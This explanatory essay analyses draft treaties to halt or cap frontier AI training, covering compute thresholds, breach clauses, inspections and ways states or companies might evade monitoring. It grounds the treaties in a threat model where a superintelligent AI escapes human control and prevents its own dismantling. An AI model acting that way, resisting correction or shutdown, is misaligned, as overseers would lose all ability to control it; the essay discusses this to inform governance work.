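# How draft treaties to halt or cap frontier AI training would find and answer violations

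## The draft treaties and how breach clauses work

A treaty to halt or cap frontier AI training would require states to stop training the most powerful AI systems, usually by forbidding any training run above a fixed amount of computation. Researchers and campaign groups have written several drafts since 2023. Most aim to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. None of the drafts is in force, and no government is negotiating one. Like any arms-control agreement, each needs breach clauses, which set out what counts as a violation, who decides whether one has occurred and how other states may respond.

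### Why one violation might be too many

The fullest case for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. Its researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building artificial superintelligence (ASI) with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, argues that a weaker premise is enough to justify a halt. Many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and no government tolerates that level of risk in the nuclear industry. The paper also argues that developers are unlikely to learn how to control ASI in time. Training sets billions or trillions of numerical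 weights automatically, and engineers can't read a model's goals from those weights or write goals into them. Companies still fail at easier tasks, such as preventing users from getting forbidden answers out of a model.

Arms-control treaties can usually survive some failures. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has stayed in force since 1970 even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. MIRI thinks a treaty on artificial superintelligence (ASI) could not survive any. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, it writes that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once" and treats a single ASI as being as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. A state that exceeds a warhead limit can dismantle the extra warheads, but MIRI thinks nobody could dismantle an ASI that had escaped human control, because it would be capable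 enough to stop them.

The same reasoning makes the drafters want every country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a US-Chinese deal without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years. In a separate post on states that stay outside, MIRI concedes that partial membership raises the odds of disaster, because careful countries slow down while reckless ones carry on. The group still thinks partial membership can work, provided the members control the supply of advanced chips.

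All of this depends on the claim that the first ASI might well escape control. Someone who finds that far-fetched has no reason to treat an oversized training run as worse than a breach of any other arms treaty. They also have good reason to object to the drawbacks that Scher and colleagues themselves list, which include lost benefits from AI, new openings for authoritarian government, the end of the American lead and leaks of sensitive information through inspections. Other writers share the worry about control but doubt that a moratorium is the answer. A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether states could verify a moratorium and would accept the monitoring it needs. The paper suggests that steering AI toward forms that favour defenders may be more feasible.

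### Counting compute

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists, so most drafts limit training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic steps, such as additions and multiplications, that chips perform to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives two reasons for the choice. Models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable, and compute comes from physical chips with few suppliers, so authorities can detect it and withhold it. The link between compute and capability is only an empirical tendency, and the paper treats a compute threshold as a first filter for spotting risky models.

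The drafts also use a unit of computing speed, the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, or about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A thousand H100s at full speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, a common threshold for a ban in the drafts, in just under twelve days. Sixteen would take two years at full speed, or four years at half speed, the rate Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates.

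The two MIRI drafts rely on that difference. They let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. A larger set is a "covered chip cluster" and must sit in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. An illegal training run on unmonitored hardware would be too slow to be practical unless the violator linked many small sets together. The drafters set the limit so low with that risk in mind.

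### The texts

Three of the proposals are complete treaty texts with numbered articles. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote the oldest, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, in 2023. It has thirteen articles, is based on a global compute cap and would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it. It would not create an enforcement agency, but the parties would promise to negotiate one.

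The MIRI book treaty, in full the Treaty on the Prevention of Artificial Superintelligence, went online in September 2025 as a companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Its writers offer it as an illustration. They say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, treat many of their numbers as best guesses, and expect governments to spread the content over several treaties. Parties would commit not to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined operationally as AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Because nobody knows where the point of no return is, they would also agree not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". A new agency with a 15-member council would run the system.

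Scher and colleagues attach the MIRI coalition agreement, which MIRI released on 18 November 2025, to their paper. The agreement's council starts with only the United States and China. Two shorter versions have since appeared. One is the *Summary*, an informal digest of all fifteen articles that MIRI issued in May 2026. The other is a paper with the original title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in the proceedings of the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), with a publication date of 15 July 2026. It refers readers to the 2025 paper for the treaty itself. MIRI announced no change to the breach clauses in either version, so the November 2025 wording is still the one to use.

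The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) is an advocacy draft that was circulating by early 2025. Scholefield and colleagues connect it with Tolga Bilge. Its distinctive idea is a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, an international body that would develop the models above the lower of the treaty's two thresholds.

The other proposals are policy papers or campaign platforms that list what a treaty should contain but don't draft its articles. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is one of these, despite its name. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed it in 2024, using the idea of "if-then commitments" that take effect when testers find red-line capabilities in a model. The Observatory followed in 2025 with the paper by Scholefield and colleagues, who propose that states pause development whenever government AI safety institutes judge its risks unacceptable.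 They leave the FLOP figure to the institutes and reject TAISC's exemption for an international laboratory.

PauseAI, a campaign group, keeps revising its proposal. PauseAI (2024) asked for an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a stop to training general systems beyond the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. PauseAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4 comparison with a score on a standard knowledge test and added that no single country should be able to veto the treaty-making process. PauseAI (2026) names the agency the AI Safety Agency and would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system.

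*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport for the campaign group ControlAI, is broader than a treaty. Its first phase would prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) for 20 years. A second phase would build international institutions able to withstand geopolitical rivalry, and a third would develop the science of AI under human control. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that countries too weak to compete in the race sign a binding agreement among themselves, without waiting for Washington and Beijing to go first, and then try to influence the superpowers. In the paper's analysis, their alternative is to ally with one superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins.

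| Text | Oversight begins at | Ban begins at |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti-Wasil treaty (2023) | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| MIRI book treaty (September 2025) | Chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | ASI itself, and training beyond the limits in Article IV |
| MIRI coalition agreement (November 2025) | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model |
| TAISC (by early 2025) | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
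| PauseAI proposal (2024 and 2025 versions) | Models above roughly 1 billion parameters | 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters or a capability limit, without a guarantee of safety |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2024, paper 2025) | A threshold for safety institutes to set | No fixed line; a pause follows a finding of unacceptable risk |

These ban thresholds are low by present standards. MIRI's *Summary* puts the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 by 2025, and Scher and colleagues note that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A state that broke a 10²⁴ cap once would most likely gain one more ordinary model. Scher and colleagues chose the figure knowing this. Nobody can say at what scale the danger starts, and better algorithms let the same amount of compute produce a more capable model each year.

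Most violations covered by a breach clause would do no harm in themselves, but the worst conceivable one would do irreversible harm. An inspector looking at a half-finished training run may not be able to tell which kind of violation it is.

### Where governments stand

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. The *Summary* outlines a gradual route that starts with a joint US-Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then adds advance notice of major training runs, and only then binding limits.

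*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that the idea of a ban had reached two legislatures that year. The American bill, which is not law, would make it US policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government answered that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

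Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the AI race. Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, had gone further the day before, calling for an immediate prohibition without waiting for another warning shot. The UN call and the two domestic bills are still far from a negotiation over any of the drafts.

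### From a rule to a response

A breach clause has to cover four steps: an obligation, a suspicion, a finding and a response. According to MIRI's summary, its coalition agreement provides for all four. Suppose a member state trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in an undeclared building. Article IV forbids runs of that size. A satellite image or a whistleblower might raise suspicion, and another member could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice, under Article X. Article XI gives the accused state five days to answer an inquiry.

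The Executive Council can act as arbitrator and decide whether a state has violated the treaty. If it confirms a violation, it may order extra monitoring or restrictions on AI work, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. Both MIRI drafts use this last term for coercive measures up to cyber sabotage and military strikes.

Under Article XII of the same agreement, members may act on credible evidence that someone is attempting to develop ASI, so a response can come before any violation is confirmed, though cyber and military action is subject to the Council's review. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the process starts when a safety institute makes a risk finding, a decision that a model is too dangerous to continue, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Only then must the state ensure a pause. If it refuses, it is in breach, but Scholefield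 and colleagues say little about what happens next. They leave enforcement to the states parties, including the one whose developer should have stopped.

Other drafts have wider gaps. The Miotti-Wasil treaty has firm obligations and a duty to report suspected projects to the UN Security Council, but it does not authorize any body to declare a violation. States in dispute would consult and seek a peaceful settlement. PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 drafts list nine ways to detect a forbidden training run, from energy monitoring to financial intelligence, but include no procedure for responding to one.

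Where a draft is silent, general international law fills in, and four of its terms come up constantly:

- A material breach is a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose (or an outright repudiation of the treaty), and it can entitle the other parties to suspend or end the treaty.
- A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that an injured state takes to push the offender back into compliance.
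- Self-defence is the right to use force in answer to an armed attack, which Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves.
- The Security Council veto is the power of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each to block a substantive resolution by voting against it.

None of these responses fits a forbidden training run well. Suspending an AI treaty in response to a material breach would free everyone else to race, which the treaty exists to prevent. Countermeasures apply pressure over time, and a training run may finish before they take effect. Training a model in a data center is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading, so a state that bombed the data center would have trouble claiming self-defence. The MIRI drafts include Protective Actions partly to supply a legal basis that the Charter does not obviously give. The coalition agreement also lists an appeal to the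 Security Council as a possible response, but either of the agreement's two founding members could veto binding measures against itself.

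## What counts as a violation

The draft treaties are meant to prevent anyone from building ASI, but their rules have to be narrow enough for an outsider to check. Most of the rules therefore concern the size of training runs and the location of chips. A few concern research and are worded much more loosely.

### The rules in each draft

Both MIRI drafts forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, the limit is 10²³ FLOP. Any training of a model from before the treaty counts as post-training. The drafters set this limit lower because of the models already in circulation. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. A limit on post-training could stop people from making their copies much more capable, even though no treaty could stop them from running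 those copies.

A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is legal only if the state reports it in advance. The MIRI book treaty, annotated on the website If Anyone Builds It, requires the training code, a FLOP estimate and supervised access to the data. The agency can refuse a run if it doesn't get enough access. If the agency neither replies within 30 days nor asks for more time, the run may go ahead. The coalition agreement is stricter. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be at the facility and approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. A run of 5 × 10²² FLOP that used a newly invented training method would break that agreement, even if the state had reported it honestly.

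A state also commits a violation if a covered chip cluster within its jurisdiction sits outside a declared facility. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building (16 chips) are exempt, but adding a third makes all of them a covered chip cluster. States have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find and declare every cluster. They must then update their register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction, so a state that scrapped old servers without this certification would also be in breach.

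Violations of the research rules are harder to define. Article VIII of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* restricts research into better methods for making frontier models, training spread across many small machines, AI paradigms other than machine learning, and improvements to AI chips or their manufacture. An office inside the agency classes each activity as either controlled, meaning the state must monitor it, or banned, meaning nobody may do, fund, teach or publish it. The coalition agreement sets a higher threshold. MIRI quotes it as covering training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a 30% saving is dramatic. The book treaty avoids that dispute by covering every improvement, but this includes a great deal of ordinary computer science, and states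 would depend on the office's rulings to know what was allowed.

Some smaller rules protect the monitoring system. The book treaty makes it a separate violation to mistreat a whistleblower or leak their identity. States also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, and not to sell AI chips to outsiders without permission.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents the Miotti-Wasil treaty, which has the same cap but a wider ban. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must regulate them, for example by requiring audits and risk assessments. The ban on possession has no exception for existing models, so a state would have to outlaw the copies of DeepSeek-R1 on its citizens' hard drives,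 which the MIRI drafts do not prohibit. The treaty also bans human-level AI and ASI at any amount of compute, but gives no test for recognising either.

PauseAI would prohibit training a general AI system that exceeds any of three limits, unless its safety can be guaranteed. The limits are 10¹² parameters (the weights that training adjusts), 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and an expected score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. In February 2025, PauseAI substituted the MMLU score for its earlier criterion, which was whether the system was likely to outperform GPT-4. Developers would also need the agency's approval for much smaller runs, starting at about 1 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of that size on 20 billion tokens (word fragments) takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute at which MIRI's reporting duty begins.

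TAISC is the most permissive on compute. It requires oversight of training runs from 10²³ FLOP and bans them from 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would violate both MIRI drafts and the Miotti-Wasil treaty but fall below TAISC's ban. It would also fall below PauseAI's compute limit, but the resulting model would probably exceed the limit on knowledge-test scores, since DeepSeek-R1 scored about 91% with less compute. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty sets no fixed threshold. A state violates it by refusing to ensure a pause after a finding of risk.

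### The presumption of intent

Article I of both MIRI drafts forbids states to develop ASI or to seek to develop it. An accuser could hardly ever prove directly that a state was seeking to develop ASI, because a developer can always claim another aim, such as building a better chatbot. The definitions in Article II of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft address this by stating that AI development that lacks the agency's explicit authorisation and violates the limits in Article IV "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The coalition agreement has the same clause.

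An accuser then has to prove how large the run was and that nobody had authorised it, but not what the developer planned. This matters most under Article XII, which permits Protective Actions on credible evidence of activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI". Because of the presumption, a state considering a cyberattack on a data center doesn't need separate evidence of purpose if it has credible evidence of an unauthorised run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The action must still be necessary and proportionate.

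Neither draft specifies whether the accused can rebut the presumption. "Shall be assumed" sounds final, and there is no procedure for rebuttal. But Article XI lets an accused state clarify what happened, which would serve little purpose if no explanation could rebut the presumption. Suppose a hospital group trains a cancer-diagnosis model with 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* lets the agency exempt medical technology, even above the cap, by a two-thirds vote of its council, but the hospitals never applied. The treaty would still class the project as an attempt to build ASI, even though everyone might agree that the model is harmless. That classification seems hard to justify as a ground for sanctions, let alone for force.

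The argument for a strict presumption is that, without one, a developer could prolong a dispute about its motives while its chips kept running. Negotiators could prevent this and still let a state rebut the presumption by requiring it to stop the run first.

The presumption is also narrow, because it applies only when a state violates the limits in Article IV. A state that hides 5,000 chips violates Article V, and a state that runs a banned research program violates Article VIII, but the treaty does not presume the aim in either case. An accuser would need other evidence of it to invoke Article XII. It is unclear whether a state that fails to report a run of 10²³ FLOP has violated a "limit" or only a reporting duty.

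### When a company breaks the rule

Companies train most frontier models, but only states can be parties to a treaty. Article IV of the MIRI drafts therefore has each party promise not to conduct a training run above the limits and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. If a defence ministry trains an oversized model, the state has broken the first promise and has no obvious excuse. If a company trains one, the state's liability depends on what "permit" means.

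Under the general law of state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's only if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state can still be liable for its own failure to act. Article I requires parties to "prohibit and prevent" ASI development, and "prevent" is more demanding than "not permit". The International Court of Justice considered a similar duty in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide. The court held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it, but does not breach the duty merely by failing to achieve the result. If a tribunal read the AI drafts the same way, a state with licences, inspectors and criminal penalties would not be in breach merely because a company had evaded them by fraud, but a state that had never appointed any inspectors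 would be.

The Miotti-Wasil treaty is less strict for governments. Its parties commit to prohibiting oversized systems and taking "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, so a state that has a serious law and tries seriously to enforce it has a good defence against a claim that it violated the treaty.

Article IV of the MIRI drafts also covers a state that catches an illegal run itself. The state must halt the run and report it, and the developer may resume only with the agency's approval (or, in the coalition agreement, the technical body's). Neither draft settles whether that state has already committed a violation. The better reading is that it has not, provided a private company was responsible and the state acted promptly. A government that knew nothing about a run did not permit it in any ordinary sense. Governments would also have good reason not to report runs if every report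 admitted a violation. The Miotti-Wasil treaty supports the same reading. It requires states to practise stopping a run "before or immediately after" it crosses the limit, so its drafters evidently expected some runs to cross it.

The same state may still have broken Article V, under which each party "shall ensure" that covered chip clusters are in declared facilities. A run above 10²⁴ FLOP almost always needs such a cluster, so if the company had hidden its chips, the state could have complied with one article and violated the next in the same event. But "ensure" may be weaker than it sounds, since in 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read a state's responsibility "to ensure" compliance by private miners as a duty of due diligence. The drafters could easily avoid this dispute by adding a sentence that protects states that report promptly.

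Cross-border projects add the question of which state is responsible. Suppose a French company trains an illegal model on chips in Malaysia, its engineers work from Canada, and all three countries are parties. The drafters' notes on If Anyone Builds It describe a nearly identical case, but only for research, in which a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Article VIII deals with this by forbidding each state to assist banned research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it or by providing chips.

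Article IV has no list for training runs like the one in Article VIII. It relies on the word "jurisdiction", which in international law can rest on nationality as well as territory. If a French company trains a model in a Malaysian data center using engineers who live in Canada, all three countries have jurisdiction over part of the run. Malaysia would be the easiest to hold responsible, because it had a duty to declare the chips and accept monitoring. France could reply that the run took place abroad, and Canada that its residents only typed commands. The council could find all three in breach, but each could blame the others. Copying Article VIII's list into Article IV would remove most of this ambiguity.

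### Overshoots, split runs and sudden changes

A company might exceed the cap by accident. Suppose it declares a run of 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but a hardware fault forces it to repeat some work and the total reaches 1.01 × 10²⁴. Article IV bans "any training run exceeding" the limit, with no margin for error and no requirement of intent. Read literally, this makes the run illegal, and if nobody authorised the excess, under the presumption it also counts as an attempt to build ASI. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that accidents should be rarer with a compute limit than with a capability limit, since developers can estimate compute before they start. Inspectors would also be watching any declared run of that size. Both make an accident less likely, but a tribunal would still have to decide how to treat one.

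The MIRI draft cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits, but it does not adopt the understanding that accompanied that treaty. Because nobody could predict a test's yield exactly, Washington and Moscow agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. An AI treaty could similarly allow declared runs to exceed the cap by a few percent, which would add almost nothing to what a model can do.

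Splitting a run is a more serious problem, because a developer can do it on purpose. The post-training cap applies to each run, so ten successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model would each comply, even though they add up to nine times the cap. A tribunal could treat them as one run, since the drafts define a training run broadly, as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and include iterative forms of training. But the state could reasonably argue that the drafters chose not to ban splitting runs, since Article V forbids states to split up chip clusters to evade the rules and Article IV contains no equivalent for training.

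Under the reporting duty, the state would have to declare all ten runs, because each is above 10²² FLOP, and the inspectors could refuse the later ones. But the state would not have to declare a hundred runs just under 10²² FLOP. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count all the compute used to train a model, including the training of any earlier model it started from.

A run can also become illegal after it has begun. Both MIRI drafts allow the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, to immediately change the limits on FLOP and chip cluster size, and the boundaries of restricted research, if waiting would pose a security risk. A change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The book treaty requires a majority vote for approval, and the coalition agreement lets the United States or China veto the change.

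Suppose a company is 70% of the way through an approved run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP when the Director-General lowers the ban threshold to 5 × 10²³. The company has already used 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but a state can violate only an obligation that binds it at the time, so the compute already spent is not a breach. Continuing the run probably is a breach, unless the earlier approval survives the change, which neither draft addresses. Neither draft includes a grace period, so the state would have to stop the run the same day.

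The presumption of intent would be awkward to apply here. Under the coalition agreement, both inspectors have approved the run in writing, which looks like explicit authorisation. Under the book treaty, the approval may be only the agency's failure to reply for 30 days, and it is doubtful that silence counts as explicit. If the council then lets the change lapse, a state that had ignored it would have breached, for a month, a limit the council never endorsed. A tribunal might reasonably find a violation and recommend no penalty.

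Surprises of this kind are less likely under the Miotti-Wasil treaty, because the parties review the cap at a conference at least once a year. But that treaty also bans possession and use, so a lower cap would make finished models illegal as well. In the MIRI drafts, a lower training limit affects only further training.

### A measure that a tribunal can apply

A rule for declaring violations must give the same answer no matter who applies it, and states must be able to apply it beforehand so that they know how to comply. The definition of ASI in the MIRI drafts meets neither requirement, because establishing that an AI is able to destroy humanity would involve an unacceptable risk. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but settles for limiting compute, which developers can estimate in advance and outsiders can check by monitoring the chips.

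A treaty that limits training compute needs to define carefully how to count it. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and a 32-bit operation involves more work than a 16-bit one. The MIRI drafts convert everything to 16-bit operations or take the raw total, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its count by switching formats. The Miotti-Wasil treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and has no conversion rule. Developers now do most training at 16 bits or fewer, so a state could argue that a huge run contained hardly any FLOP. A tribunal would probably reject that argument, but a better definition would prevent it.

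Algorithmic progress is a bigger weakness. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI believes, based on newer data, that the trend is faster. At a factor of three per year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years to keep out models of the same capability, and the unmonitored allowance would have to fall from sixteen H100s to fewer than two. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the compute needed. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

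Miotti's treaty text describes its thresholds as imperfect proxies, and an open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, calls for a procedure to lower compute thresholds over time. The MIRI drafts combine adjustable limits with the research ban, which is meant to slow algorithmic progress. MIRI admits that this is still a gamble, because the plan works only if 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train ASI with the algorithms that exist when the treaty starts, and if 10²² FLOP is too little even with algorithms developed illegally afterwards.

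One alternative to counting compute is a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of N positions, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means a better model, so a limit would forbid models that score below a certain value.

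A limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would miss much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting text. Developers under such a limit would have good reason to use more reinforcement learning.

A perplexity score is also hard to interpret. The logarithm of perplexity is cross-entropy loss, the quantity developers forecast when planning large training runs. MIRI calls this loss meaningless by itself, because someone still has to connect it to what a model can do in the real world.

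Perplexity has one clear advantage over FLOP, which is that it accounts for better algorithms, such as one that reaches the same level of prediction with a third of the compute. But it has worse problems than FLOP as a test for treaty violations. The score depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so negotiators would have to specify both. A company under a limit would want a bad score, and it could train a model to predict the test text poorly while keeping its other abilities. An inspector also needs access to the model to measure perplexity, whereas a hidden training run leaves traces in chip purchases and electricity use.

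Perplexity could still be useful for runs that states declare. The MIRI drafts already entitle the monitoring body to copies of a model during training, so its staff could measure perplexity on them. If models began to predict text much better on the same compute, the Director-General would have a reason to lower the FLOP limit, which would remain the test for a violation.

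## Evidence and challenge inspections

To prove that a state broke a cap on training, an accuser has to show where the chips were and what they were computing. Inspectors can find chips more easily than they can reconstruct a computation, so most of the rules on evidence concern hardware. The two MIRI drafts have the most detailed rules. They rely on intelligence, informants, states' own declarations and constant monitoring of declared sites, and add challenge inspections for places where someone suspects a violation.

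### Finding undeclared chips

Each state's register lists the location, type and number of the chips in its covered clusters, with serial numbers where available. A register can't reveal a site that the state left out, but it makes a later discovery much easier to judge. If inspectors find 3,000 working AI chips in a warehouse that isn't on the register, the state has a case to answer under Article V, whatever the chips were doing.

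Other states can compare the register with sales records from chip makers and distributors. Scher and colleagues expect even a classified government project to have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. But they estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The low estimate would be enough for 100 hidden sites of 1,000 chips each.

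National technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, work best on big sites. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling and need the kind of transmission lines that serve an aluminium smelter. A thousand draw only 0.7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could explain, yet they are enough to break the training cap within two weeks. Scher and colleagues rated how useful each method would be to foreign governments checking on one another:

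| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Sales records | Inspections | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
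| 100 | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

These ratings are the drafters' judgments, and nobody has tested them in a real search. The whistleblower rating at the bottom of the table looks optimistic, since a 16-chip project might involve only two or three people.

Both drafts also forbid states to deliberately hide things from national technical means. Because the definition of these means includes cyber capabilities, a state that secures a data center's network against foreign hackers could be accused of breaking the rule against interfering with them. The drafts require each state to use its technical means in line with international law, but governments disagree about whether international law permits cyber espionage.

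### Checking what declared chips are doing

A developer could break the rules by training a new model in a data center it has declared, while reporting that the chips there are only running an existing model for customers (inference).

Article VII gives inspectors continuous access to declared clusters. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables, which would hinder training while letting the operator keep serving customers. They could also require the operator to declare its workloads, then check the declaration by rerunning a sample at the agency's own facility and comparing the results.

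Neither check is conclusive. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference by network traffic, because the model spends much of the computation generating attempts at a task, which is itself inference. 1,000 H100s running at full speed for 30 days perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, but inspectors can't tell from power readings whether the chips were used for an illegal training run or for answering customers' questions.

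The drafts put the burden of this uncertainty on the operator, who must switch off the chips if the monitoring body can't be confident that they are doing only permitted work. This may be the strongest evidence rule in either text, because it lets inspectors stop a possible violation without having to prove it.

Security features built into the chips might eventually allow remote monitoring. The notes to the treaty on If Anyone Builds It cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. A year later, MIRI knew of no significant progress. Until such features exist, inspectors need physical access, but the drafts limit that access at sensitive sites. The coalition agreement, for example, allows "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" there. Such limits would give a government planning a secret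 training run good reason to put it in a military data center.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

An engineer may know things that no satellite or meter can show, such as whether a supposed medical project is really training a general model. Both MIRI drafts protect anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about a violation to the monitoring body or to another member state. They also protect relatives and close associates who are at risk. States may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison these people, confidentiality agreements can't stop them from reporting, and members must offer them asylum.

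MIRI included these clauses because nuclear safeguards have no equivalent, which leaves informants dependent on their own country's law. The drafts don't offer informants money. MIRI thinks that payment could add an incentive but that governments may see it as paying citizens to defect.

The whistleblower protection is weakest in countries whose governments are secretly breaking the treaty, which is where informants need it most. Such a government is unlikely to respect the clause and could charge an informant with an unrelated crime. Neither draft specifies who decides whether an informant acted in good faith.

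The coalition agreement could expose informants, because its technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives about compliance, unfiltered. If a Chinese technician reported a hidden cluster in China, the body would have to protect her identity but also send her report to Beijing, where officials might work out who wrote it. If a third country gave the body intelligence about either government, that government would receive it too. A Chinese or American informant would be safer going directly to a foreign government, and the agreement's protections for informants also cover such reports.

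Inspectors may also interview AI researchers to check that nobody is doing banned research. This looks practical, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. But the coalition agreement lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and few people would report their own government with one of its officials in the room.

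### How a challenge inspection would work

Article X of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" for a challenge inspection. Any member state may request one, and the agency's information division can also prompt one through its own analysis. The Executive Council then reviews the information and can ask for more, propose an inspection or drop the matter. Article X sets no deadline for this decision.

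If the council approves, the state must give inspectors access within 24 hours. Until then, other members or the agency may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The searches matter because chips are easy to move. One large truck could carry a thousand H100s, which fit in 125 eight-chip servers weighing about 16 tonnes in total. The article doesn't explain how foreign officials would reach the gate of an undeclared site before the truck left.

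Monitoring the gate doesn't prevent a violator from deleting files. Inspectors who arrived a day later might find the chips and the cooling equipment but no record of what the chips had computed. They could still prove a violation of Article V, because the cluster was undeclared, but they might not be able to prove a violation of the training limits in Article IV. The Article IV violation is the one that triggers the presumption that the developer was trying to build ASI. A violator would therefore benefit from wiping its machines even if it expected to be caught with the hardware. Negotiators could remove that benefit by extending the presumption to any state that destroys records after the council calls an inspection.

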